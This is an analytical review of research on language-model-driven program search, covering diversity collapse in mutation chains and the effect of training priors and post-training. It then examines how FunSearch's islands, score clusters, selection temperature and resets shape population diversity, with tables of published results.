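Instructions may also work differently on different models. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, asked two models to change a set share of a program, between 2% and 40%. GPT-3.5 Turbo made large changes whatever the request. GPT-4o came closer to the target, especially when a longer prompt spelled out how many lines to change. Their search used selection, but the model still determined the size of each change.

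Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared two instructions on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both loops began with one sentence about music and ran for 50 steps. When the instruction was to make the sentence sound slightly more natural, the text settled, and consecutive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95. When it was to summarise the text and negate its main idea, the text never settled, and similarity mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6. An instruction to reverse the meaning at every step was almost certain to keep the text changing, but the comparison does show that whether a model converges can depend on the instruction.

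A result from *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the mutation study. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, each of which rephrased the text, continued it or took inspiration from it. More open-ended tasks had stronger attractors, whereas in the mutation study more open-ended instructions led to more exploration.

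The two studies measure different things. Perez and colleagues call an attractor strong if a property of the final text, such as its toxicity or length, hardly depends on the starting text. A chain of stories can drift towards the same mild tone from any starting story without ever repeating one. A chain of 269 different programs could likewise be drifting towards one style of program, and counting distinct programs wouldn't reveal it.

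### Seven models

Gurkan and colleagues also ran the four instructions on seven model set-ups. Two of these were versions of other models with reasoning switched on, so that the model works through the task before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, collapsed under every instruction and visited as few as 6 programs and one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs, the starting program plus 300 mutations with no repeats. It produced 225 skeletons, compared with the blind operator's 143, though the limit of four levels may have lowered the blind operator's count.

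Models that converged under one instruction mostly converged under the others too. The two models that could be compared with and without reasoning both showed more variety with it. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which visited more programs and skeletons with reasoning under all four instructions. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning had trouble completing its chains. It got up to 15 retries per step, and its backup was the larger GPT-5.1 with reasoning on, so a reasoning model may have produced some of its mutations.

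Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so a repeat could easily change the order of the models in the middle, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 6 programs and 301. All seven set-ups used small models or models from 2025. If reasoning is what helps, stronger models may converge less, but nobody has yet run this test on them.

### Is convergence intrinsic?

Language models commonly converge by default when they mutate programs, but not in every setup. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning hardly converged, and neither did Gemini with the right instruction. Gurkan and colleagues' conclusion that convergence is intrinsic to the mutation pipeline is therefore too broad. The cause does lie in the combination of model and prompt, since blind mutation explored widely in the same language and from the same starting points.

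The experiment also used only one small language, which the models probably saw little of in training. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) studied Java in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files five times in a row to make them more readable without changing what the code does. The share of lines left unchanged was 45% in the first round, then rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%.

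The task itself partly explains this settling, since code that is already readable needs no further changes. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which makes the model's output as repeatable as possible. But when the prompt emphasised variable and function names, the model kept renaming them in about 20% of the lines, even in late rounds. A prompt that emphasised comments mostly led to stable code, with some switching back and forth.

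Peitek and colleagues also refactored two altered copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They report that all three versions approached a common form. The number of methods supports this, rising from about 3 to about 6 in each version. The similarity scores are less convincing. Similarity between the original and the copy without comments fell from 0.98 to 0.87, while similarity in the other two pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The study is good evidence that repeated rewriting slows down, but weaker evidence that different programs end up the same.

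Different starting points converge much more clearly in image loops. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a text and LLaVA describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next text. They ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting texts at seven temperatures, with 100 rounds per run. The 700 runs ended in a small set of scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms.

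Hintze and colleagues count 12 such motifs, though the number depends on the clustering, which found between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each temperature separately. When they tried 16 pairings of other models, the choice of model that described the images explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator.

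These image loops have a reason to converge that mutation chains lack. A fifty-word description leaves out part of the picture, so the image model fills in the missing details with its defaults in every round. In a mutation chain, the whole program goes into the next prompt, so nothing is lost unless the model changes it. The image loops are therefore weak evidence of how strongly programs should converge.

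Gurkan and colleagues didn't run any of the programs, so we can't tell from their counts whether behaviour narrowed as well. A high count isn't valuable in itself, because blind mutation scores very well on this measure but is a poor way to improve a program.

It is also unclear how the operator's tendencies affect the search once selection is restored. A search that accepts only improvements can't enter a two-cycle, because if B scores higher than A, it rejects the step back to A. But the model may still propose A repeatedly, which wastes evaluations without showing up in the record of accepted programs.

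## Does the model's training pull the search towards familiar solutions?

A language model's prior is the tendencies it brings to the search from training. In most systems the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen during the search, so the prior doesn't change. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that this keeps proposals close to what training made likely. That could explain why so many chains of mutations without selection returned to the same few programs. It would also mean that better selection can't fully solve diversity collapse, because selection only chooses among the programs that the model proposes.

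### Frozen weights, changing context

Redko and colleagues describe a search with a language model by two formulas:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *q*(*θ*, *c*ₖ)

*c*ₖ₊₁ = *π*(*c*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁, *y*ₖ₊₁)

Here *x*ₖ₊₁ is the next candidate, *θ* is the model's weights, and *c*ₖ is the context, which is everything in the prompt, such as the instructions and the earlier programs with their scores. Once the evaluator returns the result *y*ₖ₊₁, a rule *π* adds it to the context. Feedback therefore changes the context but not the weights.

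A classical optimiser called CMA-ES works differently. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of points, and it moves, stretches or shrinks the cloud as results come in:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *q*(*θ*ₖ)

*θ*ₖ₊₁ = *U*(*θ*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁, *y*ₖ₊₁)

CMA-ES starts with no knowledge of the task, whereas a language model can make good guesses straight away. But CMA-ES gradually adapts its sampling distribution to the task, while the model's weights stay fixed.

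The formulas alone don't prove that a frozen model adapts badly. The rule *U* is as fixed as the model's weights, and a prompt that lists every past attempt contains more information than the position and shape of a cloud. In principle, a frozen model could use such a list to search as well as CMA-ES. The hypothesis therefore needs experiments. It predicts that models use feedback poorly and do worst on tasks unlike their training data.

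Some newer systems, such as TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, update the model's weights during the search by training it on its own attempts. According to *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), this lets smaller models outperform systems such as AlphaEvolve, which rely on stronger models with frozen weights. *HarnessTTT* (2026) adds that a frozen model has to work out its design knowledge again for every task. Both points fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that updating the weights makes proposals more varied. Training on high-scoring attempts could just as well narrow them.

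### Optimising unknown functions

Redko and colleagues had models minimise unknown functions to see how they search when they know little about the task. At each of 50 steps, the prompt gave the allowed range and the earlier points with their losses, and the model replied with a new point. The table shows averages over three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is roughly the share of the allowed region that the search reached, and BBOB is a standard collection of test functions.

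| Problems | Wins: model / CMA-ES | Coverage: model / CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas, two variables | 82 / 18 | 35% / 45% |
| 100 physical systems, two variables | 40 / 60 | 22% / 71% |
| 48 BBOB functions, two variables | 26 / 22 | 26% / 37% |
| 48 BBOB functions, five variables | 13 / 35 | 20% / 41% |

Language models did worse than classical methods on two of the four sets, about as well on another, and much better on the random formulas. The paper's summary that they underperform is therefore too sweeping.

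The random formulas probably suit a greedy search. The loss is the absolute value |*F*(*x*, *y*)|, so wherever *F* changes sign, a curve of points has a perfect score of zero, and going downhill from almost anywhere may lead to such a curve. In the physical problems, the search has to recover two hidden parameters, such as the amplitude and frequency of a pendulum, and good solutions are isolated. More steps didn't help on the five-variable functions either. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 12 of 48 against CMA-ES after 50 steps, but only 5 after 100.

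A separate test confirmed that the models were greedy. Redko and colleagues showed each model ten random points with their losses and asked for five more. Every model started near the best point and took small steps from there. They did this even when the prompt asked them to imitate Bayesian optimisation, which balances searching promising areas with exploring new ones.

The coverage figures are less reliable than the win counts because a single distant point can raise coverage a lot. Redko and colleagues draw a circle (or its five-dimensional equivalent) centred on the average of all the points, large enough to include the farthest one, and compare its size with that of the allowed region. The models also differed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 71% coverage on the random formulas, well above CMA-ES, and won 89 of the 100.

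These results show that models often search narrowly, but they give little evidence about whether training pulls the search towards familiar solutions. The point (0.57, 0.46) is no more familiar from training than any other point. The models also responded to feedback, always moving towards the best result so far. Redko and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of the function falls back on what it has learned about optimisation in general, which amounts to local refinement. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

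### Rare languages and unusual sizes

Writing GPU kernels is a better test of familiarity, because some kernel languages are much more common than others. CUDA is the standard language for Nvidia's GPUs. TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler, appears far less often in The Stack, a large public collection of code. The next-token predictions of gpt-oss-120b were also less certain for TVM IR, with an average entropy of 0.099 across seven kernel operations, compared with 0.058 for CUDA.

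Redko and colleagues ran a loop of up to five iterations. One model call writes a kernel, and another suggests how to make it faster if it works or how to repair it if it doesn't. The next table gives the results for the harder of two sets of 100 kernels, with small inputs. "Fast" means correct and faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler.

| Model | CUDA: correct, iteration 1 → 5 | TVM IR: correct, iteration 1 → 5 | Fast at iteration 5: CUDA / TVM IR |
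|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% → 44% | 65% → 35% | 2% / 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% → 17% | 69% → 60% | 0% / 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% → 56% | 77% → 49% | 0% / 35% |

Feedback helped in CUDA, the common language, and hurt in TVM IR, the rare one, as the hypothesis predicts. But the models produced far more fast kernels in TVM IR than in CUDA, so familiarity with a language didn't determine how good the results were.

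The two tasks differ in more than the language. For CUDA, the model translates a Python program. For TVM IR, it receives a working but slow kernel and a syntax guide. A model that starts from working code can break it, which might explain part of the decline. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to familiarity alone from this comparison.

Redko and colleagues also compared the TVM IR loop with MetaSchedule, TVM's own tuning program. MetaSchedule mutates kernels and uses a small statistical model, updated during the search, to choose which ones to time on the hardware. The two were about even at the benchmark's original input sizes. The researchers then shrank the inputs, for example by multiplying matrices of 128 × 512 and 512 × 256 instead of 2,048 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 4,096. With the smaller inputs, MetaSchedule beat the loop on 65% to 71% of the kernels,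 depending on the language model. The loop had at most five iterations while MetaSchedule ran on its default settings, so their search budgets may not have been equal.

Redko and colleagues suspect that the models' kernels use settings suited to more common input sizes. To check, they had two models write CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, and the same few settings recurred at every size. For one kernel, about 80% of the programs used 256 threads per block (a block is a group of threads that run together), and repeating the input size at the end of the prompt made no measurable difference. This is the study's most direct evidence that training pulls proposals towards familiar choices.

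The models' habit of choosing their usual values doesn't explain MetaSchedule's wins, however. Redko and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and found that the usual values had made those kernels up to 1.76 times slower on large inputs, but at most 3% slower on the smallest ones. Something else, such as the structure of the TVM IR programs, may have given MetaSchedule its advantage.

In a final experiment, the kernel's code stayed fixed, and gpt-oss-120b had 50 tries to find good settings for it. Optuna-TPE, a classical method also given 50 tries, found the faster kernel on 14 of 18 workloads. For one type of kernel, 84% of the model's proposed thread counts fell in the lowest range the researchers defined, compared with 14% of Optuna-TPE's.

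### What an evolutionary search would change

None of these loops has islands or an archive, and the kernel loop follows a single line of descent. This matters most for the decline in TVM IR, because the percentages describe only the latest version of each kernel. A kernel that worked at first and broke later counts as a failure, whereas a search that stored its best programs would have kept the working version. Redko and colleagues also found that many TVM IR kernels improved on their first version even as others broke, and selection is designed to make use of such mixed results.

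Such a search might also avoid the greedy steps seen in function optimisation, because it can choose a parent other than the best one. Centaur, a hybrid method, relies for exploration on the classical optimiser CMA-ES, which proposes points that the language model can override. Centaur beat the plain model on 67 of the 100 physical problems and 38 of the 48 five-variable functions.

The repeated kernel settings are harder to dismiss. An island or an archive can preserve an unusual program once it exists, but it doesn't make the model more likely to write one. If the model nearly always writes 256 threads, most children on every island will have 256 threads, unless the programs in the prompt lead it to write a different number.

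### Do separate runs find the same algorithms?

If the model's training pulls the search strongly towards familiar solutions, separate runs of the same search should arrive at similar programs. LLaMEA, which evolves complete optimisation algorithms, offers some evidence. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran six versions of LLaMEA five times each with OpenAI's o4-mini, and each run produced 100 algorithms. They described each algorithm's behaviour with five numbers, such as how widely it explores and how long it goes without an improvement. They divided the space of possible behaviours into cells and recorded which cells each run passed through.

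With cells 0.1 wide, the runs of most versions joined into one large network because separate runs had visited some of the same cells. With cells 0.01 wide, the runs mostly stayed apart, so they were similar only in broad style. If each of the five numbers ranges from 0 to 1, the coarse grid has 100,000 cells and the fine one has ten billion, so a few hundred algorithms would be unlikely to share fine cells often.

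Even the coarse overlap may not come from the model's prior. All runs used the same ten test functions, and the best algorithms shared a profile with relatively little exploration, so selection would push separate runs in the same direction. Algorithms with quite different code can also behave alike. A comparison with blind mutation under the same selection would help separate these explanations, but van Stein and colleagues didn't include one.

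*Beyond Scalar Fitness* (Harell, 2026) tested how well feedback steers LLaMEA, this time with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Some prompts reported a measure of the current algorithm's behaviour and advised the model to raise or lower it. The typical value moved in the advised direction in only 37% of cases, which is no better than chance. The model may have read the feedback without adapting to it, or it may have tried to follow the advice and misjudged the effect of its changes, since an algorithm's behaviour emerges only when the code runs.

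Feedback was still useful. Neutral reports without advice worked better than instructions, and when the reports covered both behaviour and code structure, final scores varied about five times less between runs. A frozen model can evidently benefit from information in its context even when it doesn't follow directions reliably.

### Does post-training narrow the output?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be a useful assistant, often with the help of human ratings. This stage, called post-training, might make the prior narrower. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer text that sounds familiar. They model the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

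*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) + noise,

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness and *π*_ref is the probability that the model gave it before post-training. If *α* is above zero, typical answers get a bonus. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, *Verbalized Sampling* estimates *α* at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measures typicality.

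Post-training usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier self, with a strength *β*. The best solution under this penalty is

*π**(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y* | *x*)^*γ* · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Since *γ* is greater than 1, common answers become more common. Suppose that a model initially writes best fit 60% of the time, first fit 30% and tight fit 10%, that raters find all three equally useful, and that *γ* is 2. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The effective number of kinds falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

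The example shows how typicality bias could affect program search, but nobody has shown that it does. The experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* cover stories, jokes, dialogue, question answering and synthetic training data. The effect is strongest when raters consider many answers equally good. They may see two packing rules that way if both look sensible, even if one wastes far less space. But human taste has less influence where developers reward code for passing tests.

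Different models might also favour similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The average embedding similarity among 50 answers from one model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest overlapping training data, or training on text that other models wrote.

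Those similarities overstate the effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still have a similarity above 0.8, because both answers respond to the same request. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the ideas in 750 new metaphors about time, without using embeddings. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. That is strong concentration, although time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

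A step of program search differs from a request for a metaphor because the prompt contains earlier programs and an evaluator scores the result. Further training also doesn't always make output narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the data it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. In Gurkan and colleagues' mutation chains, Claude Sonnet 4 converged far more than GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, though both had been through post-training. To show that post-training narrows program search, an experiment would have to run the same search with a model before and after post-training, and count only programs that work.

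### When a strong prior helps

A pull towards familiar code can also be an advantage, because most possible programs are useless. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue this about FunSearch's work on cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, chosen so that no three are in a line, where lines may leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try, but FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

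FunSearch searched for a short program that generates the points, rather than for the points themselves. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that structured problems tend to have solutions that a short program can describe. In a related problem, a program of a few lines generates a set of 237,984 vectors. They also noticed that an earlier program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to symmetric solutions, they raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

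FunSearch tended to find symmetric solutions, even though they are rare. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to these solutions having short descriptions and partly to the model's bias towards code that resembles what people write. They didn't test how much each contributed, and FunSearch itself favours shorter programs when it chooses parents, so the tendency doesn't come from the model alone. They also think the model makes little use of the problem's description and mainly supplies varied, valid code with an occasional interesting idea. On this view, the model's prior helps more by excluding nonsensical programs than by suggesting the solution.

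LLaMEA shows a similar advantage. When language models picked points themselves, they lost to CMA-ES on the five-variable functions. But the four best algorithms that Gemini 3 Flash wrote in Harell's experiments all beat CMA-ES on 1,000 test problems, in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. The models and problems differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training on published algorithms helps a model more when it writes an optimiser than when it acts as one.

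### A narrow search can still find something new

A search narrowed by the model's prior can still produce new results. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of program once in 10,000 proposals. A run of 100 proposals, the length of a LLaMEA run, will miss it 99% of the time. A run of a million, about the scale of FunSearch, will produce it around 100 times. An experiment with five iterations per kernel can therefore show what a model tends to do, but not what a long search can find.

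Selection can shorten the wait, because successful programs enter the context and change what the model is likely to write next. Suppose a good rule needs three changes, and the model proposes each one once in 100 tries. If the changes are independent, it will propose all three together only once in a million tries. A search that keeps each partial success and builds on it needs about 300 tries on average. That only works if the intermediate programs survive, and the rough tight-fit drafts in the toy population didn't. A narrow prior does the most damage when strong selection also discards the few unusual programs the model writes.

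Example programs can also change which solutions the model is likely to produce. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) started searches from different known algorithms, which steered the model towards different regions of the search space, and some of these searches outperformed the original. The same examples can also confine the search, and it is not yet clear how to choose good ones in advance.

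Only four of FunSearch's 140 runs found its record cap set, so most runs stopped short of what the same frozen model could reach. Yet those four went beyond anything in the training data. AlphaEvolve also kept its models frozen and found constructions better than any previously known, including in matrix multiplication, which Redko and colleagues themselves list as a success. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten circle-packing records for $28 with even a very simple search, which used one model call per iteration and no islands or evolutionary database.

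A new result may still come from familiar ideas. The circle-packing search began with a standard numerical solver, and although a record shows that the packing is new, some techniques in the program may not be. Without a record to beat, it is even harder to tell whether a model discovered a solution or recalled it. In the search for scientific formulas, for example, a model may remember a textbook equation, so *LLM-SRBench* (2025) rewrites 100 known physics equations in less common forms. *A-SR* (2026) cautions that even the rewritten equations can contain recognisable pieces of the originals.

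## How does FunSearch keep its candidates apart?

FunSearch stores its population in a programs database, which maintains diversity by dividing the programs into islands and grouping those on each island into clusters. The clusters prevent many versions of one program from crowding out the others.

### From island to prompt

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used ten islands, each starting with a copy of the same seed program. For each prompt, the database picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. The new programs the model writes go back to that island, so the islands cannot affect one another between resets.

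The database groups each island's programs into clusters by score signature, which is the list of a program's scores on the separate test problems. To draw a program, the database first picks a cluster, favouring high scores, and then picks a program from that cluster, favouring short ones.

A FunSearch island keeps every valid child program, however low its score, until a reset empties the whole island. It would therefore keep the tight-fit drafts that the toy population lost, but they would help only if the database put them in prompts.

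### Clusters of programs with equal scores

Suppose an island holds nine differently worded versions of best fit and one tight-fit rule. The nine versions pack every item the same way, so they have the same signature and form one cluster. The tight-fit rule forms another cluster if it uses a different number of bins on at least one test problem. If the two clusters had equal scores, FunSearch would pick each with a 50% chance, whereas choosing a program at random from all ten would pick best fit 90% of the time.

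Clustering by score only helps against programs whose scores are exactly equal. Changing a threshold of the tight-fit rule from 7 to 6 will probably change the bin count on at least one test instance, which puts the new version in its own cluster. So a family of 50 variants can occupy 50 clusters.

Programs built on different ideas can also share a cluster, especially when the search uses only one test problem. If a cap-set search tests only dimension eight, the signature is a single number, and all programs that build a set of 448 points fall into one cluster, whatever method they use. A MAP-Elites archive could separate them by some other feature.

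Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, measured how much two algorithms can differ when they produce the same result. Across 18 such pairs of sorting and shortest-path algorithms, the average similarity of the intermediate steps was only 0.46 out of 1.

Within a cluster, all programs have the same scores, so extra length has gained nothing. The preference for short programs is mild, however. In the released code, DeepMind's *program_database.py* (2023), the shortest program in a cluster is never more than 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest. With one program of 100 characters and one of 200, the chances are 62% and 38%. (The formula printed in the article has a sign slip that would favour long programs.)

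### Choosing a cluster by score

If cluster *i* has score *s*ᵢ, for example the average of the scores in its signature, the chance of picking it is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the selection temperature. Suppose there are three clusters with scores of 10, 9 and 8. At *T* = 1, the exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.14, so the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.25, the ratio is 1 : 0.018 : 0.0003, and the chances are about 98%, 2% and 0.03%. Lowering the temperature therefore increases selection pressure.

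The temperature falls as the island fills up:

*T* = *T*₀ · (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*).

Here *n* is the number of programs on the island, *N* is the length of a cycle, and *n* mod *N* is the remainder when *n* is divided by *N*. With *T*₀ = 1 and *N* = 30,000, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.25 after 22,500 programs and to almost zero just before 30,000, then jumps back to 1. Draws are spread fairly broadly across clusters at the start of each cycle, but almost all of them pick the best cluster by the end.

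FunSearch's cycle is 30,000 programs long, and its temperature *T*₀ is 0.1. At that temperature, a cluster one point behind another is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. In a cap-set search, a program's score is the size of its set, so a program whose set is one smaller than the best appears in almost no prompts.

A temperature of 0.1 can favor better programs strongly or barely at all, depending on the units of the score. Suppose an island has one cluster each for best fit, first fit and a tight-fit draft, which waste 5.8%, 6.4% and 7%. A problem on FunSearch's smallest benchmark needs about 48 bins, so the draft uses roughly 0.6 bins more than best fit on average. If the score counts bins, the clusters' chances of being picked at the start of a cycle are about 94%, 5% and 0.3%. Halfway through the cycle, the draft's chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator instead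 returned the waste as a fraction, such as 0.058, the chances at the start would be nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 31%.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the same *T*₀ for all their problems. *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025) used FunSearch with an island temperature between 10 and 100 to search for faster calculations in particle physics. A selection temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

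Strong selection also makes the two programs in a prompt more alike. The released code draws them independently, so both can come from the same cluster. If each draw has a 94% chance of picking a best-fit program, about 89% of prompts contain two of them. If the best-fit cluster has only one member, those prompts contain the same program twice.

### The four-hourly reset

Every four hours, the database ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worse half. For each emptied island, it picks one of the five surviving islands at random and copies over that island's best program. The emptied island restarts from this program alone, with its temperature reset to the maximum. No other programs move between islands.

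Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to several small experiments running in parallel. An experiment can get stuck when most of its programs are hard to improve, and the reset replaces it with a more promising one. But FunSearch ranks each island only by its best program. An island with several early versions of a good idea ranks below an island with one well-tuned best-fit rule, and the reset deletes all of those early versions.

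Resets also limit how far an island gets through the temperature cycle. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that reproducing one of their searches takes two million samples over two days. At that rate, each island gets at most 17,000 programs between resets, little more than half a cycle. A restarted island therefore reaches the lowest temperatures only if it survives the next reset.

Two later systems empty an island only after it has stopped improving, and they keep more of what was on it. In *TIDE* (2026), the language model combines the stagnant island's best program with the best program overall. *Evo-B&B* (2026) keeps the island's best program and adds the best overall, along with two good programs from other islands that behave differently.

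### How quickly the islands become related

Each reset reduces the number of separate lines of descent. After the first reset, the ten islands trace back to only five of the original ten. To see how this continues, assume that an island's chance of surviving doesn't depend on its ancestry.

Ten islands form 45 pairs. After a reset, ten of these pairs consist of two survivors, which were different islands before the reset. In each of the other 35 pairs, at least one island is a fresh copy, and the chance that both trace back to the same island is 1/5. For a random pair, the chance is therefore

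(35/45) · (1/5) = 7/45, or about 16%.

After *k* resets, the share of pairs with a common ancestor island is 1 − (38/45)^*k*:

| Resets | Hours | Pairs that share an ancestor island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 8 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 49% |
| 8 | 32 | 74% |
| 12 | 48 | 87% |

By the end of a two-day search, most of the islands would be relatives.

In a real search, an island's survival depends on its score, which could make lines disappear much faster. Suppose one island gets ahead and its descendants keep the lead. Its copies start with its best program, so they land in the better half too. If the leading line holds two of the five surviving islands, it supplies the programs for two of the five emptied ones on average. The line therefore doubles at each reset, from one island to two, four and eight, and holds all ten after about four resets, or 16 hours. Without a lasting leader, lines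 disappear more slowly, because the fifth-best island is as likely to supply a copy as the best one.

Two islands that restart from the same program can diverge over the next four hours, so related islands don't necessarily hold similar programs. Unrelated islands can also end up with the same ideas, since all started from the same seed and use the same model.

### Do separate islands hold different programs?

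Zhang and Lu measured how differently the programs on FunSearch's islands behave. Their measure, BehaveSim, records the partial solutions a program produces as it runs, such as the growing list of cities on a tour. It then aligns the records of two programs and averages the differences. At several points in a search, Zhang and Lu sampled 50 programs from each of ten islands and compared programs from the same island and from different islands.

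A modified version of FunSearch places each new program on the island whose programs behave most like it, rather than on its parents' island. In the same comparison, this version's programs were more alike within an island and less alike between islands than the original's.

That is almost bound to happen when the same measure is used both to sort the programs and to evaluate the result. The modified version also starts with 100 different programs, grouped by behaviour, instead of ten copies of one seed. Still, the comparison shows that FunSearch's islands overlap in behaviour more than they need to, because separating programs by ancestry only loosely separates them by what they do.

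FunSearch's results show that even complete isolation doesn't guarantee different ideas. One task was to build admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Three of five separate runs on a 12-dimensional version found a set of the maximum possible size. All three sets had the symmetry that FunSearch tends to favour, although less than 1% of maximum-size sets have it. This convergence did no harm, because no admissible set of this type can be larger.

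### How much the runs differ

How reliably FunSearch succeeds depends heavily on the problem:

| Problem | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets in 8 dimensions | 140 | 4 found the record set of 512 points |
| Admissible sets, 12 dimensions | 5 | 3 found a maximum-size set |
| Symmetric admissible sets, 15 dimensions | 5 | 2 found a maximum-size set |
| Symmetric admissible sets, 24 dimensions | 5 | all improved the known bound on cap-set growth |
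| Bin packing, Weibull item sizes | 10 | all beat best fit, with 0.44% waste on average against 3.90% |

Only 4 of the 140 cap-set runs found the record set, and at that rate it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of finding it. The other 136 runs may have lost diversity or may have been unlucky. The published results don't show which, because they include the final set sizes but no measure of how varied each population was.

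*X-evolve* (2025) matched FunSearch's record cap set size of 512 in eight dimensions with another system based on language models, and Karapetyan and Karapetyan (2026), in *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets*, still give 512 as the best known size. FunSearch also raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) has since raised it to 2.2292, a gain four times as large. So even though all 15 admissible-set runs beat the old bound of 2.2180, clearly better constructions remained to be found.

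Because single runs vary so much, starting many runs may work better than continuing one. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* with a new implementation of FunSearch. Ellenberg also worked on the original. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, on three problems. The first was to find large cap sets in eight dimensions. The second was to choose as many whole numbers as possible within a fixed range, under a condition related to gaps between primes. The third was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid, with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Higher scores are better on all three.

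| Problem | Best of 8 short runs | Long run, resets every 15 minutes | Long run, resets every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | 379 | 370 | 349 |
| Whole numbers | 582 | 498 | 561 |
| Grid points | 90 | 90 | 86 |

Each long run used about six times as many tokens as the eight short runs combined, yet none beat the best short run. One long run tied it on the grid points, and the short runs' lead on cap sets is small, so Ellenberg and colleagues go too far in reporting that the short runs were substantially better on all three problems. The advantage also comes from picking the best of eight, since the average short cap-set run scored 348, about the same as the weaker long run.

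Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that a long run may get stuck because the earlier programs in its prompts influence the model too strongly. Resets might also contribute, since they can leave a long run with a single line of descent, whereas eight separate runs always keep eight. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also doesn't show how often to reset, because frequent resets did better on two problems and worse on the third, with one run each.

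### Testing the islands separately

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch without separate islands in one of a series of experiments that each removed one component. The task was to find a symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions with 3,003 vectors, the maximum size. They ran each version five times, with about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Runs that found a maximum-size set |
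|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| Always the initial prompt, no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| Model writes the full list of vectors' order, not just a scoring function | 0 of 5 |

The complete system succeeded twice and the single-island version never did, which is weak evidence that the islands help. If the islands made no difference and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the complete system 22% of the time. The complete system also found larger sets on average, which gives the islands some support, but the single-island version still found large sets. Removing evolution or the fixed code around the scoring function hurt the results much more.

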